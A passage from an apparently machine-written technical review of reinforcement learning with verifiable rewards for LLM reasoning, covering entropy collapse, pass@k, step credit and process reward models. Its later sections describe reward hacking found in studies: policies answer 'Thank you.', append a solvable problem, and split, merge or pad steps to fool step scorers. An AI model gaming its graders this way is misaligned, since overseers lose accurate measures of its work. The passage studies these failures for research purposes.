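Later work thus supports the general relation Cui and colleagues described, in which reinforcing likely choices lowers entropy and reinforcing rare ones raises it, but not the use of their covariance to predict what happens at a particular token.

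### Does better performance require lower entropy?

Cui and colleagues also found that a simple curve linked entropy to performance $R$ on test problems:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. Performance reaches its ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. GRPO and two other training rules gave the same curve. Cui and colleagues describe training as trading entropy for reward, but acknowledge that studies with other models or data found different patterns.

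A close fit does not show that losing entropy causes the improvement. Entropy and performance both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could link them even if neither caused the other. Entropy can also fall under random rewards, which carry no information about correct answers.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether performance could improve without a loss of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that applied whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the bonus.

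They also measured the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy. The fitted curve implies a strong negative correlation on every benchmark, but they found one only on LiveCodeBench (−0.89). The correlation ranged from −0.15 to +0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks and was +0.63 on an instruction-following test. The curve may still describe many runs in which nobody intervenes to preserve entropy. But a model can improve without losing entropy, so $b-a$ is not a fixed limit on what it can learn.

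### Rewarded tokens and overconfidence

Jin and colleagues traced the entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. After training, entropy was 0.018 with ordinary GRPO, 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, and 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. Likely tokens appear in most rollouts, so they receive most of the positive credit. Raising their probability lowers the probability of every token the policy did not sample. Negative advantages mostly take probability away from likely tokens and spread it over the alternatives.

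GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit, so it also reinforces the invalid steps in flawed positives. If the policy already takes such a step often, each lucky success makes it more common and leaves less probability for valid alternatives. Training only on negative advantages removes this positive credit, but it lowered average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks to 42.7%, from 45.0% with ordinary GRPO.

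The model also became overconfident. Before training, it usually gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its wrong ones. After GRPO, it gave higher probabilities to both, and the gap between them narrowed, so its confidence was a less reliable sign of whether a response was right. An entropy penalty made the overconfidence worse, and an entropy bonus reduced it. Jin and colleagues conclude that miscalibration and entropy collapse are closely associated, but do not establish that one causes the other. Dividing by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec found to cause overconfidence about random outcomes, might contribute to both.

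### Narrower answers on hard problems

RLVR training can change a model's behaviour on very hard problems, even though a group of responses with no correct answers has no effect under GRPO. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared two small Qwen2.5 models with their RLVR-trained versions, drawing 256 responses per MATH problem and calculating the entropy of the final answers. Entropy was lower after training at every level of difficulty, including on problems that the base models never or almost never solved.

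On those problems, the trained models gave fewer different answers, most of them wrong. The updates that caused this came from easier problems, since all problems share the same parameters. (For the smaller pair, the base and trained models also received different prompts, which may account for part of the difference.)

Kim and colleagues argue that training sacrifices the hardest problems, but the counts behind this claim are small. On the test set, the smaller base model solved 18 problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. After training, the model never solved three of them, solved eleven between one and four times, and solved the other four more than four times. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts can easily fail to solve it in another 256 by chance.

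Kim and colleagues also found that RLVR training does more than make the model repeat solutions it already preferred. When they fine-tuned the smaller base model on its own correct responses, its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on correct responses from the RLVR-trained model raised its accuracy to 74.2%. The trained model's solutions were evidently better examples to learn from, although they did not check whether the reasoning in those solutions was more often sound.

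### Problems gained and lost

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that models lose variety because training continues on problems they can already solve. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts, called pass@$k$, is $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@$k$ rises with $p$ at a rate of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is almost zero for large $k$ unless $p$ is tiny. A policy that succeeds in one attempt out of eight is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can make success more reliable, but it adds almost nothing to pass@256 and can make the policy's solutions less varied.

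In one experiment, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs (passes through the data) raised the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

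Across three held-out benchmarks, the base model solved 711 of 976 problems at least once in 256 attempts. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of the other 265. By epoch 20, it solved 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model could solve.

Some of these changes are due to luck in sampling, but if training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equally common. Chen and colleagues also counted the problems that had at least five correct answers in one set of 256 and none in the other, which would be unlikely if the success rate had stayed the same. They found 32 such losses and only three such gains, which is strong evidence of a real net loss by the end of training.

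These counts include problems solved by lucky guesses, because Chen and colleagues scored a response as correct if any boxed expression in it matched the reference answer, without checking the reasoning. Losing a problem that the base model had solved only by guessing would not mean that the model had become worse at reasoning. Checking the base model's correct responses to the 152 lost problems would show how many it had solved with sound reasoning.

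Stopping training earlier keeps some of the lost problems solvable. Chen and colleagues also propose Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives most weight to problems with no correct rollouts and ignores those with four or more correct out of eight. The table gives results on Minerva. The 5-epoch row is an earlier checkpoint of the 20-epoch run. Both the 20-epoch run and the run with gating gave correct responses less weight than wrong ones.

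| Training | Accuracy | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 20 epochs | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| 5 epochs | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Boundary gating | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Gating kept pass@256 at the base model's level but gave up some accuracy. It also counts lucky guesses as solutions, so if guessing succeeds in four of eight attempts, training on that problem stops even if the policy has never found a valid derivation. The results come from one training run per method, one set of training problems and models of about seven billion parameters.

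### Raising the clipping bound and limiting rewarded tokens

Other remedies act on tokens instead of problems. GRPO's upper clipping limit restricts probability increases much more for rare tokens than for common ones, so *DAPO* raised it from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower limit at 0.2. This lets rare tokens in correct rollouts gain more probability.

Cui and colleagues instead limit the influence of the few tokens with very high covariance. In the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method ignores a random selection of high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 45.8 with GRPO, 47.2 with the raised bound, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov.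 For the seven-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were at most 2.0 points. The raised bound helped early on, but training later became unstable.

Jin and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also tested a method that reduces the weight of tokens with positive advantages when entropy falls below a target. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
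|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Raised upper bound | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Positive tokens reweighted by entropy | 0.19 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| Positive tokens dropped at random | 0.06 | 44.9% | 73.1% |

Preserving entropy helped mainly when the model had many attempts. Pass@64 rose by 1.8 to 4.5 points, while accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of ordinary GRPO. Making one update per batch instead of four did about as well on pass@64 as most of the methods designed to preserve entropy. Dropping positive tokens at random gave almost the same accuracy as Clip-Cov, so choosing them by covariance may add little, though Clip-Cov had a higher pass@64. KL-Cov, the best method in Cui and colleagues' experiments, had the lowest accuracy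 here, so its advantage does not carry over to every model.

### Bonuses for exploration

A developer can also reward entropy directly. Cui and colleagues found that a small bonus had little effect, a large one made entropy rise uncontrollably, and one in between kept entropy stable but did not outperform the other methods. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage, which gives more credit to tokens where the policy was uncertain. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, this method ended with slightly lower entropy than plain GRPO. Hao and colleagues explain that updates at uncertain tokens change entropy more in either direction, so giving those tokens extra credit can speed up an entropy collapse already under way.

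Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, found that a bonus for unlikely responses helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on MATH-500. A penalty on such responses had the opposite effect. They suggest that variety helps more when a problem has many correct solutions, but that the bonus also makes wrong responses more varied, which lowers accuracy.

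Their method, differential smoothing, therefore gives the bonus only to correct responses. A correct response $y$ receives

$$R(y) - \gamma \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the bonus and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. In the ideal balance between reward and a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, ordinary rewards keep correct responses in their original proportions, so one that starts out 19 times as likely as another stays 19 times as likely. With the bonus, the probability of a correct response becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma/\beta}$, so setting $\gamma=\beta/2$ reduces the ratio to about 4.4.

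In practice, training may never sample a rare correct response, in which case the bonus cannot help it. Gai and colleagues report gains in both accuracy and pass@k on all the models and tasks they tested, with improvements of up to 6.7% on the 2024 AIME. But a response counts as correct whenever its final answer earns the reward, even if its reasoning is flawed. The bonus is larger for rarer correct responses whether they derive the answer or guess it, so a rare lucky guess gets a larger bonus than a common derivation.

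Training could instead give a bonus for final answers that the policy rarely produces. This would counter the narrowing that Kim and colleagues measured, and could lead the policy to produce new answers on problems it has not solved. But it would not preserve a derivation that leads to the same answer as a common guess, because both would receive the same bonus.

### Varied strategies and sound ones

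None of these studies shows that high entropy preserves sound strategies. They measure entropy, variety or correct final answers, not whether each step is valid. A policy can have high entropy because it words the same flawed argument in many ways. *Reasoning with Exploration* reports that models tend to check and correct their work, and to produce rare solutions, where entropy is high. These are correlations, and a rare solution may be flawed.

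High entropy could still help sound reasoning indirectly. In the example of the guess and the derivation, the policy can learn that deriving works better only if it keeps trying derivations. Whether high entropy helps in real training depends on how often the surviving alternatives are sound. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without one of these remedies, judging the reasoning behind its correct answers, and counting the different sound approaches it uses on each problem.

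## Can credit be given to single steps using only final answers?

Researchers can remove much of the noise that comes from giving every step the same credit, without judging the steps themselves. They cut a response off part-way, let the model finish it several times, and count how often it reaches the correct answer.

### Measuring what a step contributes

The continuation value $V_t$ is now the policy's chance of reaching a correct answer once it has taken step $t$. A step's advantage is how much the step changes this value, $V_t - V_{t-1}$.

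Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, estimate these values by sampling. Their method keeps PPO's clipped update but replaces its critic with the following procedure:

1. Split each response into steps, at line breaks for GSM8K and mostly at punctuation for MATH.
2. Give the policy the problem and the response up to the end of a step, and sample $K$ continuations (nine by default).
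3. Use the share of continuations with a correct answer as the estimate of $V_t$.
4. Subtract the previous estimate, and give the difference to every token in the step.

The continuations only supply the estimates, and the policy trains on the original responses.

In one of the paper's examples, $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$, and the task is to find $g(4)$. The solver needs the $x$ for which $f(x)=4$, but the model calculated $f(4)$ instead. That step received −0.6. Every other step received 0, including a second error, where the model put 5 into the formula instead of 4. The second error wasn't penalized because the response already had no chance of success.

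### Noise and cost

Suppose a step has no effect, and the policy succeeds half the time both before and after it. The correct credit is 0, but uniform credit (the reward minus the average) gives it +0.5 or −0.5. Estimates from continuations have these typical errors:

| Credit | Typical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 |
| One continuation per point | 0.71 |
| Three continuations per point | 0.41 |
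| Nine continuations per point | 0.24 |

With one continuation per point, the credit for such a step is noisier than uniform credit, because it is the difference between two rough estimates. The errors shrink as the chance of success approaches 0 or 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested all three numbers of continuations, and accuracy rose with each increase.

Even with nine continuations, an error of 0.24 is large compared with what most steps contribute. When a model had to write $(4+3c)/7 + 2$ as a single fraction, the routine step of writing 2 as 14/7 received −0.3, and adding the two fractions received +0.4. A single underestimate between the two steps would explain both numbers.

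The expected update is the same as the plain policy gradient's for any number of continuations. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, adds that the estimates are right on average only for the sampling procedure used. Feeding text back into a model may not exactly restore the state the model was in when it first wrote that text.

VinePPO's estimates were much more accurate than those of PPO's critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each point to get nearly exact values, then compared how well each method picked the best of five possible next steps. The critic did little better than chance for most of training, although it looked well trained by a standard measure.

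VinePPO's sampling takes a lot of computation. A response with eight steps has seven boundaries between steps, and nine continuations from each makes 63. If the steps are equally long, these contain about 30 times as much text as the response. The average training step took 380 seconds, compared with 80 for PPO, on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 583 compared with 312 on one with seven billion. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time on the smaller model and two-thirds on the larger, because it needed far fewer training steps.

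That comparison is with PPO, which also has to train a critic. Sampling takes even more compute when responses are long. If steps keep the same length, doubling a response's length doubles both the number of boundaries and the average length of a continuation, so the amount of extra text sampled quadruples.

### Longer segments and shared continuations

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by estimating values at fewer points. In SPO-chain, the version for short responses, each segment ends once it contains five tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9.

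Confident tokens can be skipped because they hardly change the chance of success. Suppose the policy writes a token with probability $\pi$, and the value is $V'$ after that token and $V_{\text{other}}$ on average after the alternatives. The value before the token is $V = \pi V' + (1-\pi)V_{\text{other}}$, so

$$V' - V = (1-\pi)(V' - V_{\text{other}}).$$

A token with a probability of 0.99 can therefore change the chance of success by at most 0.01. SPO also trains only on the uncertain tokens in each segment. The table shows the accuracy of the 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

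| Method | Trained on all tokens | Trained on uncertain tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment credit adds 9.3 points over GRPO when both methods train on all tokens, but only 3.1 when both train only on uncertain tokens. Training GRPO only on uncertain tokens therefore recovers much of SPO's lead over ordinary GRPO without sampling any continuations. SPO-chain also stayed ahead of GRPO when both had the same training time. But in Singh and colleagues' *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, plain GRPO did better than continuation estimates at equal compute, so the comparison is unsettled. If the policy writes an invalid step with near certainty, skipping confident tokens leaves that step unpenalized when the answer is wrong, a drawback the SPO paper does not discuss.

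For long responses, SPO-tree also trains on the continuations. The policy generates six openings for each problem, six continuations of each opening and six endings for each continuation, for a total of 216 complete responses that share much of their text. The value at each branching point is the average value of its branches. A segment's advantage is its value minus the average value of the segments that start from the same point.

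Guo and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The next table shows its accuracy on MATH-500 under different length limits.

| Token limit | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4K | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32K | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO falls from 11.6 points to 0.8 as the token limit rises. The SPO-tree model mainly learned to reach its answers in fewer tokens, and solved few additional problems when it had enough tokens to finish. SPO-tree trained only on uncertain tokens while GRPO trained on all tokens, which may explain part of the lead.

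Other researchers are trying to improve the critic instead. *TPPO* (2026) trains a critic to predict the log-odds of success by adding up scores along the response, so the method doesn't need to sample extra continuations.

### Answers written along the way

Reasoning models often write down an answer, reconsider it and write another. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) assign credit with a method called DASH, which compares each of these intermediate answers with the reference answer. The text between one answer and the next gets positive credit if the next answer is correct and negative credit if it is wrong. Repeating a correct answer gets less credit each time, and the penalty for a wrong answer grows the longer the model takes to reach it.

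If a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4, then reconsiders and gives 1/6 as its final answer, GRPO penalises the whole response. DASH penalises only the text after 1/4 and gives slight positive credit to the text before it. It also gives the whole response a higher reward than a response that never reached the correct answer.

DASH raised a four-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 57.0% to 57.5% when added to GRPO, and from 58.1% to 59.5% when added to Dr. GRPO. On two other models, the gains over GRPO were 1.5 and 4.1 points. When Lee and colleagues removed the higher reward for responses that had found and then abandoned the correct answer, the average fell to 54.6%, below plain GRPO, so the segment credit alone did not produce the gain.

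DASH does not check how the model reached an intermediate answer. If the model gets 1/4 by striking out the sixes, that text earns positive credit. If it then states that the method is invalid, tries to divide properly and gets a wrong answer, DASH penalises the passage containing the valid objection.

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares tokens across responses to the same problem. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. A token gets extra credit if its features resemble those in correct responses more than those in wrong ones. The method improved average accuracy by up to 6.63% in mathematics and 5.57% in programming. But it would also give extra credit to a shortcut that appears mainly in correct responses.

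### Protecting the valid part of a wrong response

*CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, the teacher, to find where a failed response first goes wrong. The teacher starts by solving the problem itself. If the answer checker accepts its solution, the teacher judges the policy's responses and marks the first mistake in each wrong one. Otherwise, training on that problem uses ordinary GRPO.

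In the recommended setting, Cliff replaces the negative credit before the first mistake with zero, then shifts all the credit so that it averages zero over the group's tokens. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, all eight are the same length, and each wrong one makes its first mistake halfway through.

| Tokens | GRPO | Cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| Wrong response, before the first mistake | −1.00 | −0.25 |
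| Wrong response, from the first mistake on | −1.00 | −1.25 |

The valid steps in this example still receive a penalty, but a much smaller one. Giving them as much positive credit as a correct response before the shift worked less well. Responses grew from about 1,500 to 1,960 tokens on average, and accuracy fell from 65.7% to 64.0%. Han and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to lengthen the valid part before attempting anything difficult.

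Finding the mistake helped more than the teacher's verdicts alone. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics with the strongest teacher.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the answer checker | 61.7% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with the teacher's verdicts | 62.4% | 49.9% |
| Cliff | 65.7% | 51.7% |

In programming, Phi-4-mini did equally well with Cliff and with the verdicts alone (24.9%).

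Cliff protects valid steps in wrong responses, but it doesn't directly withhold credit from invalid steps in correct ones, because every token in a response judged correct gets the same positive credit. However, the teacher sometimes rejects a response with a correct answer because the reasoning is flawed. The teacher's verdict appears to replace the checker's during training. If so, some responses with correct answers but flawed reasoning lose their reward.

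Cliff's teacher reads the reasoning, so it uses information that final answers can't provide. It has a verified solution to judge against, but it may still miss many flawed positives. Yeadon and colleagues found that knowing the correct answer helped model judges catch errors in wrong solutions but not in flawed positives.

### An invalid step that raises the chance of success

Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of reaching the correct answer to a contest problem. It then writes a false claim that resembles a step in a well-known solution, and from there it recalls the correct answer 90% of the time. The table compares this claim with two valid steps the policy could have taken instead.

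| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim that prompts recall | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Valid remark | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Valid start of a long derivation | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

In this example, the false claim gets more credit than either valid step, and the start of the derivation loses credit because the policy often makes mistakes later. The numbers are invented, but the miracle steps described by Mang and colleagues, where a correct value follows a failed derivation, suggest that models do recall answers this way.

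Uniform credit also gives the false claim +0.4 on average, but finer credit does so more reliably. If a successful response contains the false claim and several valid remarks that don't affect the outcome, uniform credit reinforces all of them, while exact step credit reinforces only the false claim.

Giving credit to single steps based on final answers reduces noise, so training discourages invalid steps faster when they usually lead to wrong answers. For example, if a policy strikes out digits in every fraction, training would sooner penalize that step rather than the text around it. But this kind of credit also speeds up the reinforcement of invalid steps that usually produce correct answers.

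Another model could write the continuations, since Jia and colleagues' result on using advantages as step rewards holds whichever policy supplies the values. This would remove the credit for recall only if the other model did not also know the answer.

### The effect on flawed positives

The main results for VinePPO, SPO, DASH, SAEPO and Cliff are final-answer accuracies. None includes a count of flawed positives before and after training, so they do not show whether finer credit makes correct answers more or less likely to come from sound reasoning.

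At the same accuracy on training problems, VinePPO was more accurate on test problems than methods that give every step the same credit. This suggests that it learned fewer patterns that hold only in the training set, but a shortcut that also works on the test problems would produce the same result.

During Cliff's training, the first mistake in wrong responses moved to about halfway through the response within roughly 50 training steps, then stayed there. This suggests that the early reasoning in failed attempts became sounder, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning in successful attempts did. Han and colleagues also report that the teacher and the answer checker agreed on 85% to 90% of responses. In many of the disagreements, the teacher rejected a response whose final answer was correct. Some of these responses were flawed positives, but others were rejected because the teacher made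 an error.

A more direct test would take solutions that reach the correct answer but contain steps experts have marked as invalid, such as those in ProcessBench, and estimate the chance of a correct answer before and after each invalid step. The share of invalid steps that raise this chance would show how often step credit reinforces a mistake even when it is measured perfectly.

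## Can rewarding the steps as well as the answer solve the problem?

When training rewards only final answers, it reinforces any invalid step that makes a right answer more likely. To discourage such a step, training has to evaluate the step itself. A process reward model, or step scorer, takes the problem and the solution so far as input and scores each step. The score is usually an estimate of the probability that the step is valid.

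### Where step labels come from

Training a step scorer is a classification task. If $\ell_t$ is 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one, the developer adjusts the scores $s_t$ to minimise

$$-\sum_t \big[\ell_t \log s_t + (1-\ell_t)\log(1-s_t)\big],$$

which is lowest when the scores match the labels. The labels can come from people, from sampled continuations or from another model.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. They used this dataset, PRM800K, to train a scorer that chose among finished solutions. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the scorer chose a correct one on 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers. They did not use the scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions, a task that turned out to be much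 harder.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled steps without human annotators. They sampled continuations from each step, as VinePPO later did, and set the step's label to the share that reached the right answer, or to 1 if any of them did. But like VinePPO's step credit, these labels give high scores to a false claim that helps the model recall the answer.

A model judge can label the steps directly. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B check each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times without seeing the reference answer, and took the majority verdict on every step. On a sample of 788 steps, the majority verdict matched the researchers' own labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Showing the judge the reference answer produced a slightly worse scorer (66.4 against 67.5 on ProcessBench). Rahman and colleagues attribute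 this to the judge accepting flawed steps in solutions with right answers, the same bias that Yeadon and colleagues measured in physics.

On the same benchmark, Math-Shepherd's scorer reaches 31.5, and a Qwen scorer trained on the human labels reaches 56.5. Both have seven billion parameters, while the ScalePRM scorer has 14 billion, so better labels may not explain the whole difference in scores.

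### DeepSeek-R1's objections

DeepSeek-AI listed step scorers among its unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and gave three reasons. Single steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels did not scale. Finally, a policy learns to exploit any learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes resources and complicates the process.

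The objection about labels has weakened most since then, as the ProcessBench scores suggest. The objection about exploitation has held up well. PURE, ScalePRM, PROF and the video-editing study described below all include runs that used a learned scorer's step scores directly as rewards, and each reports exploitation in at least one of those runs.

### Four ways to combine the two rewards

The effect of step scores on a flawed positive depends heavily on how the training rule uses them. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions for 16/64. Three divide properly, one cancels the sixes, and four contain one invalid step and end in a wrong answer. The four solutions with the right answer have three steps each, and the other four have four steps each. Cancelling the sixes is the second step of its solution, and the second step of every other solution is valid. The scorer gives 0.9 to every valid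 step and 0.1 to every invalid one.

| Method | Formula | Credit for the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | $R$ | +1.00 |
| Adding | $R + \beta\,\bar s$ | +0.71 |
| Gating | $R$ if every step passes, otherwise 0 | −0.77 |
| Filtering | $R$, using only correct rollouts with the highest $\bar s$ | none, if filtered out |
| Decaying | $A^{\text{out}} + \lambda_u A^{\text{step}}_t$, with $\lambda_u \to 0$ | −0.32 at $\lambda_u = 0.5$, +1.00 at 0 |

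$\bar s$ is a rollout's average step score, and $\beta$ is 0.8. In the last row, $A^{\text{out}}$ is the usual group advantage, and $A^{\text{step}}_t$ compares the score of step $t$ with the scores at the same position in the other rollouts. The weight $\lambda_u$ depends on $u$, the number of training updates so far.

Adding barely helps in this example, because the reward for the right answer is much larger than the penalty for one bad step. Gating turns the credit negative. FAPO's penalty is a milder gate that scores flawed positives below soundly reasoned right answers but above wrong ones. The rubric scores in Mang and colleagues' study also withhold part of the reward. Decaying restores the strike's full credit by the end of training, so it can help only if the policy has stopped using the strike by then.

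### Sums and minimums

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and the third is invalid. The total is 2.8, and the steps receive 2.8, 1.9, 1.0 and 0.9 before any baseline is subtracted. The invalid third step gets more credit than the valid fourth one, and every easy step the policy adds raises the total.

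Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with the minimum in a method called PURE. If $w$ is the position of the lowest score, step $t$ receives

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(s_t,\dots,s_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

The four steps now get 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. (The actual code uses a smooth approximation, which weights each score by $e^{-s_t/T}$ with $T = 0.1$.) The next table shows how three changes to the solution affect its total score.

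| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| The same with four more steps at 0.9 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The same without the weak step | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only "Thank you.", if the scorer gives it 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A model can raise its minimum step score a great deal by leaving out a step that might score badly or by not attempting the problem, although padding the solution with extra steps cannot raise it.

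Both weaknesses appeared in training. Cheng and colleagues trained a scorer on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems from MATH. When they rewarded the sum of a solution's step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. Steps that planned the approach scored well, while steps that did the mathematics often scored badly, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem. When they used the lowest step score instead, training was stable for more than 200 training steps and reached the accuracy of answer-only training in about 30% as many.

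Without any answer check, however, the run with the minimum also failed. At training step 270, the policy began to produce responses such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or empty ones. The scorer gives such openings high scores because it processes text from left to right, before it is clear that no solution will follow. Cheng and colleagues consider this failure inevitable with scorers of this design. In another variant, a baseline that grew with the number of reasoning steps led the policy to put its whole solution into one very long step.

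Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented the exploit in the main experiment. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 39.5% before training, 48.3% with answer rewards alone, 49.3% with step scores alone and 53.3% with both. Nearly all of the combined method's five-point lead over answer rewards comes from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the combined method averaged about 46% and answer rewards alone about 45%. Results from two other Qwen models are better evidence for the combined method, which led by about 3.5 points even without AMC23. These figures are for the best saved version of each model, so they leave out any later decline.

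### A collapse within five updates

Combining the rewards did not always keep training stable. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Up to step 360, only wrong responses were highly repetitive or hit the length limit. At step 361, some responses with correct answers had these problems too, and five updates later reward and accuracy had fallen sharply.

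The answer checker gave these responses full marks, and the step scorer did not penalize the repetition because its training data contained no similar examples. Cheng and colleagues tried to withhold the answer reward from repetitive responses, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed. They blame the collapse on the rewards for these responses. The timing fits that explanation, but a policy that was already breaking down would also start to repeat itself.

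### Padding, merging and appended problems

The scorer in ScalePRM is harder to fool with an empty response because it reads the finished solution. It writes out its reasoning about each step, labels the step, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the solution. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four rewards based on this scorer, and the model exploited each one in a different way. Answer-only training reached an average accuracy of 38% across MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

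| Reward | Exploit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict $y$ alone | Append a problem that the policy can solve | 41.1% |
| $0.6\,y + 0.4\,k/n$, where $k$ of $n$ steps are valid | Split easy steps | Lowest of the four |
| Verdict's advantage, kept only on steps whose label agrees with its sign | Add steps until the scorer misses the errors | 44.0% |
| $0.8\,A^{\text{verdict}} + 0.2\,A^{\text{step}}$ | Merge all steps into one | 41.2% |

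In the first exploit, the policy failed to solve the given problem, then added a different problem with a correct solution, and the scorer graded that one. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero. A simple rule stopped this by requiring one answer section, one boxed result and nothing after the answer.

Splitting valid steps increases the second reward because it is based on the share of steps that are valid. If three of five steps are valid, the share is 60%. Dividing each valid step into three raises it to nine out of eleven, or 82%, without correcting the two invalid steps. Between training steps 80 and 270, the policy's solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 as the policy spread simple additions over several lines. Merging steps is a response to the fourth reward, which divides each step's score by the number of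 steps. A valid step adds 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 1 if it is the only step.

The third reward addresses flawed positives most directly. It gives invalid steps zero credit instead of positive credit when the scorer accepts a solution, and it doesn't penalize valid steps when the scorer rejects one. It also gave the best accuracy. But it works only while the scorer finds the invalid steps. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions became so long that the scorer found few invalid steps.

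The paper's main result comes from using the verdict alone as the reward, which gives every token the same credit. Training this way gave an average of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for rewards based on the true answers. Coin-toss rewards brought no improvement here, so the gain does not look spurious. Training with a scorer that labelled the steps without writing out its reasoning gave only 44.1%. The gain therefore seems to depend more on careful judging of the whole solution than on separate credit for each step. Rahman and colleagues measured final answers and did not count flawed positives.

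### Step scores as a filter

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, keep the step scores out of the reward. Their method, PROF, generates more rollouts than it needs, for example 16 to keep 8. It ranks the correct ones by

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\,n = 1 \text{ or } n \ge N\,],$$

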